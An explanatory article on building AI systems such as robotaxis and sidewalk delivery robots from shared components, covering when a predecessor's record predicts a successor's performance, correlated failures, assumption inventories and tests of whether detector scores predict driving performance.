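# AI systems built from shared components: what capability carries over and which failures they have in common

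## Why a shared component does not settle what a new system can do

Component reuse in artificial intelligence means building a new system around parts that already work in another one. The parts may be hardware, such as a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), or learned, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in an image. Companies that make self-driving vehicles, robots and software built on language models reuse components mainly because training data and trained networks are expensive to produce. Reuse also lets a company argue, before the new system has a record of its own, that cameras and a network that have performed well in one machine for years should perform well in the next.

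To judge how much of that argument is right, we need to define four terms. A *component* is any part of a system that a company can use in another, such as a sensor, a trained network, a dataset or a piece of software. A *system* is the whole that acts in the world, including its brakes and body. The *predecessor* is the older system, which has a known record. The *successor* is the newer system, which engineers design separately but with some of the predecessor's components.

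When a new system shares a component with its predecessor, there are two questions to answer: whether the predecessor's performance predicts the new system's, and whether both fail in the same situations or because of the same fault. People often treat these as one question, but the answer to either can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

In an invented example, a company runs a robotaxi, A, which has a good record, and wants to launch a pavement delivery robot, B, which has no record yet. Both use the same cameras and the same perception network, the trained model that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. But separate teams built their planners, bodies and brakes.

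Avride, for example, operates both robotaxis and delivery robots. The delivery robots are about 85 cm high and travel at up to 8 km/h. According to Avride's *delivery robot* product page, they use the same self-driving technology as the company's cars, adapted for slow travel among pedestrians.

There is a good case for sharing a network between machines. Engineers need to collect and label a rare scene or repair a fault in the network only once, and every machine that uses it can benefit. Avride claims in *Let us do the driving* that its cars and robots learn from one another, and an Avride executive named Fokin told Auto Futures that the two also share simulation tools, cloud storage and data analysis. He added that the robots, already a commercial product, were giving the company operating experience while it prepared its robotaxi service, so lessons can also pass from the robots to the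 cars. In *Autonomous Robot Deliveries*, a video from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Toby Snuggs, speaking for a robot operator, described sidewalk robots with the same back-end software and sensor sets as the company's self-driving cars. These companies are describing their own products, but the claims are plausible, and a network that has worked well for years is a better starting point than an untried one.

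According to *Abstraction Engineering* (2024), engineers cannot directly reuse an AI component in a new context, even after checking its quality in the old one, because it is unclear which results transfer and which checks they have to repeat.

### One decision, from sensor to brakes

Suppose a person steps off the kerb in front of A. The cameras record an image, and the perception network marks a pedestrian in it, with a position and a speed. A prediction module estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds, and a planner computes a path and a speed for the car. A controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands. The car then takes some distance to stop, which depends on its mass, tyres and brakes.

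Real software divides this work in different ways. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the perception component receives camera images, lidar points and radar objects, along with the vehicle's position and a map. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists four outputs that go to the planner: moving objects, the points of obstacles to avoid, a grid of blind spots, and the state of the traffic lights. Autoware's perception component also includes prediction. A company that says two machines "share perception" may therefore mean they share prediction too, or only the detector.

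Improving one component can do little for the whole system. Suppose each of the six links from sensor to machine works in 99 situations out of 100, and their failures are independent. The whole chain then works in 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent, of situations. Making the perception network perfect would raise that to about 95 percent. In real systems the links affect one another, since a cautious planner can compensate for a weak detector and a hasty one can fail despite a good detector.

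A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an example of such waste. A test car running Uber's own driving system was approaching at 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road. The system's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). That was early enough, since the car covers about 110 metres in that time, far more than it needs to stop on a dry road. The system tracked her until the collision but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it registered that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone. Uber's engineers had also added "action suppression",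 which delayed planned braking for a full second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as one of the contributing factors.

A system can do the wrong thing even when its perception is correct. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at reduced speed. Waymo reported the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form that manufacturers file with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's interim remedy, which reached all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, used map changes and weather-related restrictions to keep the cars away from such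 roads.

Safety engineers have an established way to handle such cases. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. A car heading into deep water is in a hazardous state however the network has labeled the water. The object detector's reliability still matters, but as lower-level evidence. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), claims that the detector classifies an object correctly, locates it accurately and does so in time support the claim that the whole system is safe enough.

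### Three ways the inference breaks

**The component receives different inputs.** B's cameras are the same model as A's, but they sit lower and closer to people. When a pedestrian is fully visible from the roof of a car, only their legs and shopping bag may be visible from the pavement. B also encounters scenes that hardly ever occur on the road. Roman Nefedov, Avride's head of autonomous delivery, gives the example of fresh cement that looks just like ordinary grey pavement (Nefedov (2026), in *Context is king*).

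Even when all the images are of familiar kinds, the proportions of each kind can change. The *operating conditions* of a system are the situations it meets and how often it meets each. Its *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that it fails in a situation drawn at random from that mix. Suppose the network's errors cause a failure in 1 of every 1,000 open scenes and 1 of every 50 close crowds, on either machine. If 95 percent of A's situations are open scenes and the rest are close crowds, its pfd is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500. If B's mix is the reverse, its pfd is 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 1 in 50. B fails about ten times as often as A, even though the network is unchanged.

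*CUBICS* (2026) turns this weighting into a method. Each learned component gets a contract that states assumptions about the situations it will meet and a guarantee about how it behaves in each of them. Engineers combine the two to get the component's overall contribution to risk, which they can update with evidence from operation. The guarantees might still hold in B even where the assumptions do not.

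**The rest of the system uses the outputs differently.** Suppose the network misses a visible pedestrian in 1 frame out of 10, and reports a pedestrian in 1 out of 10 frames that contain nobody. A's planner brakes only if three frames in a row show a pedestrian. B's planner brakes if any of the last three does. If errors in successive frames are independent, A's planner fails to brake for a real person in 27 percent of three-frame windows (1 − 0.9³), and B's in 0.1 percent (0.1³). On an empty path, A brakes unnecessarily in 0.1 percent of windows and B in 27 percent. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to repeat, which narrows the gap, but the two systems still behave very differently given identical detections.

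Researchers have met the same dependence when scoring perception by its effect on driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) was an early proposal to judge detections by their influence on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) acknowledges that the score for the same perception input may change with the planner, so only scores obtained with the same planner are comparable. By contrast, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that ordinary detection scores correlated strongly with driving performance. But those experiments used a particular planner, PlanT, and the paper acknowledges that other planners might rely on other cues.

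Engineers cannot learn most of this by replaying A's stored images, because the next image is the same whatever the planner does. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it meets next, as in real use. Suppose both planners react 0.3 seconds late. A, at 50 km/h, is then about 4.2 metres closer to the pedestrian, and B, at 8 km/h, is about 0.7 metres closer. The next image and the room left to stop change accordingly.

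**Different errors matter in the new task.** A car that brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian risks being hit from behind, so engineers tune road systems to avoid false alarms. A robot at walking pace loses only a few seconds if it stops for nothing. But the robot passes people at arm's length, so a 30 cm error in a person's position can lead to contact, while the same error matters little to a car that leaves a metre and a half of clearance. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians and requires them to give way to people and cyclists, and in May one of Avride's robots bumped into a woman on a Philadelphia pavement (PhillyVoice, *More food delivery robots — now from Grubhub — will start taking orders*, 2026). The cause is not public, but a 30 cm position error would hardly affect an average detection score from the road.

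What a system needs to detect depends on its task. Autoware excludes grass, newspapers and plastic bags from the obstacles that a vehicle must avoid, which is sensible for a car but possibly wrong for a small robot whose wheels can sink or tangle. Correct detection is sometimes not enough either, because identifying a police officer does not show whether the officer is walking home or at a crime scene. Nefedov describes how Avride added a separate vision-language model (a model that interprets images and text together) in the cloud for such cases. It checks a snapshot from the robot every few seconds and alerts a human assistant if the scene looks unusual.

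B may do better or worse than A. The lidar on Avride's robot detects objects up to 60 metres away, which gives the robot 27 seconds of warning at 8 km/h but would give a car at 50 km/h only a little over 4 seconds. According to *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), the effect of a learned component on safety can only be studied within its system and its operational context. This creates a difficulty for the many developers who, according to the same paper, get their learned components from third parties.

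### Failing alone and failing together

Now suppose testing has established that A and B each have a pfd of 1 in 100. If both face the same 10,000 situations, each fails in 100 of them. How often do both fail?

If systems A and B each fail in 100 of 10,000 situations, those rates alone do not determine how often both fail together. If the failures are *independent*, so that A failing does not change the chance of B failing, B fails in about 1 percent of the 100 situations where A fails, giving a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. If both systems fail in exactly the same situations, the joint rate is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher. If they share half their failures, it is 1 in 200. Failures are *correlated* when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent, and statisticians have several ways to measure the difference.

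The same counting shows why the two questions need separate answers. If A fails in 10 of the 10,000 situations and B fails in 500, including all of A's 10, then A's failure rate is a poor estimate of B's, but B fails in every situation where A does. If each fails in 100 situations with no overlap, their failure rates are equal, but a list of A's failures would not identify any of B's.

Sharing a network makes A and B more likely to fail in the same situations. If the network cannot make out a person in a dark coat against low sun, both planners lack that information. The size of this effect is still partly an open question. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested the "component sharing hypothesis", that systems built on the same data or models increasingly give the same people the same outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing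 a pre-trained model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted it to each task. Their benchmarks concern algorithmic fairness, so the finding applies only indirectly to robots, but it does count against assuming that A and B must fail alike.

Copies of one system are the extreme case of sharing components. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. They were running the same driving system on the same kind of scene, so their errors were not independent. If they had been, and each car had a 1 in 100 chance of making that error, seven cars picked in advance would all make it once in 100 trillion tries. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding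 other hazards, or both. Sharing a system also makes it possible to update every car quickly. According to the same filing, Waymo began a software update on June 16, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had it. The recall covers only cars that can operate on freeways without a driver. Other cars may have the same fault but never encounter the situation that exposes it.

Systems that share only some parts are harder to judge than copies. In August 2026 Avride recalled the driving software on 223 cars, three months after NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes (NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026)). The cars could move sideways towards a vehicle in the next lane without leaving a safe margin, and Avride's updates restricted such manoeuvres. If the fault was in how the planner chose lane changes,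 a delivery robot on a pavement may have no equivalent fault. If the network misjudged the other vehicle's position or speed, a delivery robot with the same network could make the same mistake at a crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) does not attribute the fault to either part and does not mention the robots.

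## Listing what is shared and what each component assumes

An *inventory* lists the components that two systems share, how closely the two versions of each component match, and what must be true for each component to work. If Avride's engineers keep one, they can check whether the delivery robots share the fault behind the August recall. An assessor should ask for the inventory before looking at any test results, because it shows which results could apply to the new system.

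The list starts with the sensors, including their firmware and mounting positions on the vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) counts the mounting positions as part of the perception subsystem, along with the sensors and the software. By that definition, moving a camera produces a different subsystem even if the camera and the network stay the same.

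Raw recordings and labels need separate lines, because people can label the same recording in different ways. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people who work on perception systems at five companies. One described annotators who were unsure which lane to assign to a car that was changing lanes. If A and B train on the same labels, both networks learn from the same confusion, even if they have nothing else in common. Several interviewees also wanted to trace models and datasets as well as code, because otherwise it is hard to tell which part caused a failure.

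The next items on the list are the pre-trained weights (the numbers that a network acquires in training), the code that prepares images and filters detections, and the simulators and test sets. Simulators and test sets are easy to forget because they do not go into the product. But if A's simulator renders wet roads badly and B's team uses it too, both teams can miss the same problem.

The last entries are suppliers and update channels, the routes by which new versions arrive. Two products with different names may come from one supplier and contain the same backbone, a pre-trained model on which engineers build a system for a particular task. Updates can change a component after the assessment. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company whose software searched documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A scheduled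 job silently switched the model that computed embeddings for the documents, but not the one used for users' questions. The search went on returning documents, and a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days before a user complained. The incident report is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check it, but it is a good reason to put a version number and a date on every line of the list.

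Next to each entry, the assessor records how close the two versions are:

- *Identical*: both systems use the same thing. For software, a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) comes out the same on both machines.
- *Fine-tuned*: engineers took the predecessor's weights and trained them further on new data.
- *Retrained by the same recipe*: engineers ran the same training program on the same or equivalent data, but from a fresh start.
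- *Only similar*: the two versions share a name, a design or a product family, and little else is certain.

Even small changes to a shared component matter. Compressing A's network to fit B's smaller computer changes its weights, so B's team needs to check that the compressed network still gives the same detections.

### Why the same recipe gives a different component

A number called the random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training images, so two networks trained in the same way but with different seeds will differ. Companies sometimes describe such networks as "the same" when they mean that the training method was the same.

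D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. On average, any two copies disagreed on 16 percent of the standard test images and 51 percent of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

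The explanation is *underspecification*. Many different sets of weights solve the training task about equally well and score about the same on the standard test. Some of them handle pixelation better than others, but nothing in the training procedure favours those, so which set training produces depends on the random seed.

Classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights can still disagree. The same researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from one pre-trained model, and the copies disagreed on 6 percent of the standard images and 25 percent of the ObjectNet images. These rates are lower than the earlier ones, but the larger classifier was also more accurate, so the shared starting point may not be the reason.

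Their experiment with eye scans is closer to the case of A and B because it involves a new camera. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start. The copies' accuracy varied more on a camera type that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had confidence scores that were about equally trustworthy on four familiar camera types, but on the fifth, one copy's scores were clearly more trustworthy than the other's. The fifth camera type supplied only 287 images, and like the other experiments, this was a laboratory test designed to resemble deployment. Still, a company would be in the same situation if it retrained A's network by the same recipe, got the same score on A's test set, and installed the result behind different cameras.

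A later paper, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), proposes measuring the problem by training a set of models that solve the same task in different ways. The more such models researchers can find, the further the task is from having a single solution, and the less they can infer about any one model from a good test score.

When a network is retrained with the same recipe, an assessor should therefore treat it as a new component and repeat the tests that matter for B. The inventory should still list the shared recipe, because networks trained on the same data may share failures, as Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest.

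### Writing down the assumptions

A component reused unchanged can fail if the new system breaks an assumption that the old system satisfied. One example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, on 4 June 1996, as described in the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which used its own sensors to work out the rocket's orientation and movement, had practically the same design as Ariane 4's, especially in its software. One software function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers left it in, apparently because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

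About 30 seconds after lift-off, the function tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The software had no protection against this error, so the unit shut down. A backup unit with identical hardware and software had already failed in the same way, one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

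The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. They were right for Ariane 4. But the code did not record their reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody compared the limit with the new flight path. The board concluded that a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault.

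An inventory would have recorded in a single line that the software assumed the horizontal velocity value fits in 16 bits, and that this was true for Ariane 4 but had not been checked for Ariane 5. The backup unit could protect the rocket only against a failure that affected one unit at a time.

Carmakers have a procedure for this kind of problem, because suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle will use it. In ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, such a part is a *safety element out of context*. The supplier develops the part using written assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements. The company that installs the part checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If an assumption is wrong, engineers have to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

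Hoss and colleagues suggest that this procedure could help organise the development of a perception subsystem while the rest of the driving system is still unknown. But they also point out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can specify everything a component should do, and nobody can write a complete specification for recognising pedestrians. A list of assumptions for a perception network will always have gaps, so checking every line does not prove that the network is safe in B.

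UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, takes a different approach. The manufacturer has to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Parts that the manufacturer bought or kept from an older product fall under this too, and the case has to deal with the risks they bring. In the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a claim that perception performs acceptably needs at least two figures: how often it misses objects and how often it reports objects that are not there. For a reused network, an assessor should ask on which vehicle the company measured them. (Whether years of operation without failure can count as evidence, an argument known as *proven in use*, is a separate matter with its own rules.)

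What should the list contain for a perception network?

**Sensor position and resolution.** On flat ground, the distance to a point equals the camera's height divided by the tangent of the point's angle below the horizon. Suppose A's camera is 1.8 metres above the road and B's is 0.6 metres above it. A point about 5.7 degrees below the horizon is 18 metres from A's camera (1.8 / 0.1) but only 6 metres from B's. A network that learned from A's images to judge distance by height in the image could therefore place a person at three times the true distance when used on B. At 8 km/h, B would reach that person in 2.7 seconds instead of the expected 8.1. Resolution also matters because halving it makes a person at 20 metres cover as many pixels as a person at 40 metres did before.

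**Range of inputs.** This covers distances, speeds, sizes and brightness. A's training images may contain thousands of people 10 metres from the lens but none half a metre from it.

**Timing.** Some detectors estimate speed by dividing an object's change in position by the time between frames. Suppose a measurement error makes the estimated position of a person standing still jump by 10 cm from one frame to the next. The person seems to move at 0.2 metres per second if the frames are half a second apart, but at 1 metre per second, close to walking pace, if they are a tenth of a second apart.

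**Confidence thresholds.** A network usually gives each detection a score, and the software discards those below a threshold. Suppose detections with a score of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time on A's cameras but 60 percent of the time on B's. Even if A's team chose the threshold carefully, it will let through twice as many false detections at that score on B's cameras. The eye-scan experiment shows that the relation between score and accuracy can change with the camera, and can change differently in two networks from the same recipe.

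The entry should give the **operating conditions** in which the component has been tested, meaning the places, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. An engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues suggested sorting camera data by the same categories, which reveals conditions with little or no data.

### What happens when the cameras move

Researchers have measured how much performance can drop when an assumption about sensors is broken. In *Towards Sensor Data Abstraction of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Reichert, Lang and colleagues (2021) explain that this happens because training data carries traces of the sensors that recorded it. They cite a network that was supposed to work out the relative position of two patches of a photograph from their content, but seems to have used the colour fringes produced by the lens instead. Reichert and colleagues did not measure any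 drop in performance. They thought it was infeasible to record the same journeys with many sensor arrangements in reality, and proposed doing it in simulation.

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated the same scenes from the camera positions of an SUV and of a subcompact, where the six cameras sat 50 cm lower and closer together. They trained six detectors on one set of images and tested them on the other. The detectors lost an average of 19.6 points in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

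The loss depended heavily on the detector's design. StreamPETR scored 52.7 on the subcompact after training on subcompact images, but 17.3 after training on SUV images. BEVFormer scored 61.1 and 50.8 in the same two cases. It uses a fixed grid of the ground around the car and the cameras' known positions to find the part of the image that belongs to each cell. The researchers think this makes it less sensitive to camera placement. When detectors moved from the SUV to the subcompact, the average error in an object's position grew by 34 cm, which is enough to matter for a robot that passes people at arm's length.

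A low camera has some disadvantage even when the detector was trained on images taken from the same height. Detectors trained and run on the subcompact, whose cameras are higher than B's, scored 3.4 points lower on average than those trained and run on the SUV, because nearby objects block more of the view from lower down.

*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 14 camera arrangements. Three of the four detectors tested lost almost all their performance when the cameras' field of view changed, although the scenes were the same. Even the best detector averaged only about 16 out of 100 on the arrangement it had trained on, so the relative losses are more informative than the scores.

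They also propose a measure of how different two arrangements are, which an engineer can compute before any test drive. It pairs up the cameras of the two vehicles so that the total difference is as small as possible, then combines the result with a penalty for having different numbers of cameras:

distance = α × (average difference between paired cameras) + (1 − α) × (difference in number / larger number)

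The difference between two paired cameras is a weighted sum of their differences in position, viewing direction and field of view, and α sets how much the two parts count. If A has eight cameras and B has six, the second fraction is 2/8, or 0.25. On arrangements that the researchers had not used to set the weights, the measure ranked transfer difficulty fairly well for three detectors, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 (1 would be a perfect ranking), but the correlation for the fourth was only 0.10. The measure leaves out lens distortion and differences in colour. An engineer could use it to decide which vehicles to test first, but not to predict a score.

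Lidar has similar problems. One track of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) tests detectors on lidar positions not in their training data, because such changes often cause a substantial loss of accuracy. Moving a lidar changes how densely its points fall on an object and where its blind spots are, and a small error in its recorded position can shift the estimated positions of objects. Replacing one kind of sensor with another is a bigger change and, according to Reichert and colleagues, typically requires retraining the whole network.

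Results from real vehicles support this. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a published detector on a vehicle with five cameras. They gave it the correct positions and angles of the new cameras, yet it scored only 4.1 out of 100 on detecting vehicles. Its weights still reflected the original camera setup. The network had learned a relation between image rows and distance that depended on the height of the original cameras, and it had been trained on frames half a second apart, while the new cameras recorded a frame every tenth of a second.

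The team then corrected for these differences without retraining the network. Redrawing the images as the original cameras would have recorded them raised the score to 20.0. Correcting for camera height added little on this vehicle, but restoring the original time between frames raised the score to 42.0. The city and traffic had also changed, so the uncorrected score does not measure the effect of the cameras alone. Still, the weights stayed the same throughout, so the mismatch with the sensors must account for much of the loss.

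These studies suggest that new sensor positions can cause a large loss, which can often be partly repaired. Embacher and colleagues recovered more than half of their loss by generating training images from the new viewpoint. The inventory should list the repaired version separately, because A's record does not cover the added code or the new weights.

### The inventory for the robotaxi and the delivery robot

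The table applies this to A and B, with invented details where the example has so far left them open.

| Component | Match | Assumption on A | Situation on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Identical | Lenses stay clean | Unknown: more dirt near the ground |
| Camera positions | Different | 1.8 m above the road | Broken: 0.6 m |
| Perception network | Identical | People at least 2 m away, frames 0.1 s apart | Broken: people at arm's length, frames 0.2 s apart |
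| Labels | Identical | Grass and plastic bags are not obstacles | Broken: they can stop small wheels |
| Confidence threshold | Identical | A score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time | Unknown: measure again |
| Simulator | Similar | Models cars and roads well | Unknown: pavements are new |
| Test set | Identical | Represents A's journeys | Broken: almost no pavement scenes |
| Update channel | Identical | Engineers test each update on A | Broken: nobody tests it on B |
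| Planner and brakes | Not shared | None carried over | Test from the beginning |

The company would most like to claim credit for the perception network, which is identical in A and B. But two of the network's assumptions do not hold for B, so its results on A give little evidence of how well it will detect people close to B. An assessor who read only the second column would miss this. The update channel is also easy to overlook, but a new version that improves A could make B worse on the same day.

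The unknown entries often take the least work to resolve. For example, remeasuring the confidence threshold requires a few thousand labeled images from B's cameras, but no driving decisions. The broken entries require either a change to the system or new evidence that the difference does no harm.

### When a supplier will not say where a model came from

A company that buys a network may not be able to fill in the table, because suppliers often treat their training data and backbones as trade secrets. But an assessor can request much of the necessary information without the data itself: the height and angle of the training cameras, the time between frames, the range of distances, the conditions the data covers, and whether another named product uses the same weights. The contract can also require the supplier to announce every new version before installing it.

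Two suppliers that will not show their models to a customer may agree to show them to an independent laboratory, which reports only whether the models are related. Matching checksums prove that two files are identical, but closely related models can have different checksums because changing a single weight changes the checksum. The laboratory would need to compare the weights themselves, which usually stay close to the original network's after light fine-tuning.

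Tests can supply some of the missing information. Zhu and colleagues used a detector from Autoware, whose developers had not published the positions of their training cameras. They chose a camera-height correction using one of their own vehicles and applied it unchanged to another. With this and their other corrections, the detector's score on recorded data from the second vehicle rose from 20.4 to 47.7. They found hidden assumptions in other detectors by feeding in blank images and examining what remained in the network's internal features.

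An assessor who has access only to the outputs can run simpler tests, such as shifting the images up or down, dropping every second frame or dimming the picture, and note when the detections go wrong. These tests can reveal some assumptions but cannot rule out others.

While the origin of B's model is unknown, the safe assumption to record in the inventory depends on the assessor's purpose. To predict B's performance, the assessor should treat the model as new and give it no credit for A's record. To look for failures that A and B share, they should treat it as identical to A's model. Making both assumptions requires more testing, and the buyer can ask the supplier either to pay for those tests or to disclose more about the model.

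## Testing whether a component's score predicts the whole system's performance

A's team can hand over a detection score for the perception network that B will reuse. Engineers run a *component-swap test* to find out how well such a score predicts the behaviour of a whole system. They collect several versions of the component, of varying quality, and score each one on its own using labeled data. Then they install each version in the finished system, keep everything else the same, run the system in closed loop through the same situations, and score its performance. Finally, they compute how strongly the component scores correlate with the system scores.

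The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. A high r means that versions with better component scores make better systems, but those systems may still not be good enough. If B bumped into people once a day with its worst network and once a week with its best, r could be 0.95 even though none of the networks would be acceptable.

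The rest of the system has to stay fixed because teams that build good detectors often build good planners too. If each detector were tested with its own team's planner, the correlation between detector score and system performance would partly reflect the quality of the planners. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a strict version of the test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Every run used the same detector and braking controller, and the researchers changed only how the software applied the detector to the camera image. A separate program steered the car without any information about other road users, so only perception could cause differences in braking. The researchers ran each variant on 155 routes with three traffic patterns. The paper's own method, which directs the detector to places where an object would change the planner's decision, caused significantly fewer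 unnecessary hard stops than any other perception variant. The paper claims an improvement only in braking behaviour, not in driving safety. Because every variant used the same detector network, a score for that network alone could not have predicted the difference in hard stops.

### Sixteen detectors in one driving system

The best-known such test on object detectors is *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, by Tim Schreier and three colleagues. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved a copy of each after 36 hours of training and another after 72. They then tested all 16 detectors on the same 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, about 1.5 km long and full of traffic, using the same tracking software, planner and controller. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly, so the only possible perception errors were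 about other road users.

The system score was CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. One component score was average precision, the measure behind the mAP scores of the camera-position studies. Another was the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which gives half its weight to average precision and half to errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. The correlation with the driving score was 0.852 for NDS and 0.805 for average precision. Both predicted the number of collisions better, at about 0.90. Computing the detection scores took about four minutes per detector, while the drives took three days, so a company has a strong incentive to rely on the detection score.

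Sixteen detectors are a small sample, though. A standard way to get a rough 95 percent interval for a correlation is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.852, z is 1.263, and with n = 16 its standard error is 0.277. The range within 1.96 standard errors of z is 0.720 to 1.807, which converts back to correlations from 0.62 to 0.95.

Suppose an assessor picks the higher-scoring of two detectors. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the system also drives better with that detector is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between detector score and driving performance. For a correlation of 0.852, that chance is 82 percent, so the assessor would pick the wrong detector about one time in six. The chance of a wrong pick is 29 percent at the low end of the interval for r and 10 percent at the high end.

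Even this interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two copies of one design resemble each other, so the study has fewer than 16 independent detectors. If each pair counted as one, n would be 8 and the interval would run from 0.37 to 0.97. Including half-trained copies probably also widened the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. The score is a less reliable guide for a company choosing between two fully trained networks with similar scores.

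The detection scores also covered the same situations as the driving scores, because both came from the same drives. Schreier and colleagues logged the lidar data and the objects' true positions on each route, then scored the detector on those logs. The score A's team provides, by contrast, comes from A's test set, which contains almost no pavement scenes.

The correlation was also measured with only one planner. The software passed an object to that planner only after tracking it for four frames in a row, so a false detection in one frame never reached it. B's planner needs only one frame to brake, so it would stop constantly with a network that makes many brief false detections. The correlation between detection score and performance could therefore be quite different in B.

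### When an average hides the error that matters

Most detection scores count a missed object the same way wherever it is. Take the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a car's detector finds nine of the ten other cars nearby, with no false detections, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.95. The F1 is the same whether the missed car is parked behind a fence or about to hit the car carrying the detector.

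*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated accident in which a car approaches an intersection and its perception system misses another vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, because the system detects most of the other objects, but the paper's object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. For each object, that score multiplies how critical it is to detect the object (mainly how soon and how closely it will meet the car) by how severe a collision would be, so the worst case gets 16 times the weight of an ordinary one.

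Across 159 accident scenarios, the average F1 score was 0.974, while the object safety score averaged 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019. The researchers generated the detections with statistical sensor models they could control, not trained networks, so the example does not show how often a real detector makes such an error. They also found that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios, which makes the problem easy to overlook. A score can barely change in a fatal scene even if it tracks driving quality well over thousands of ordinary ones.

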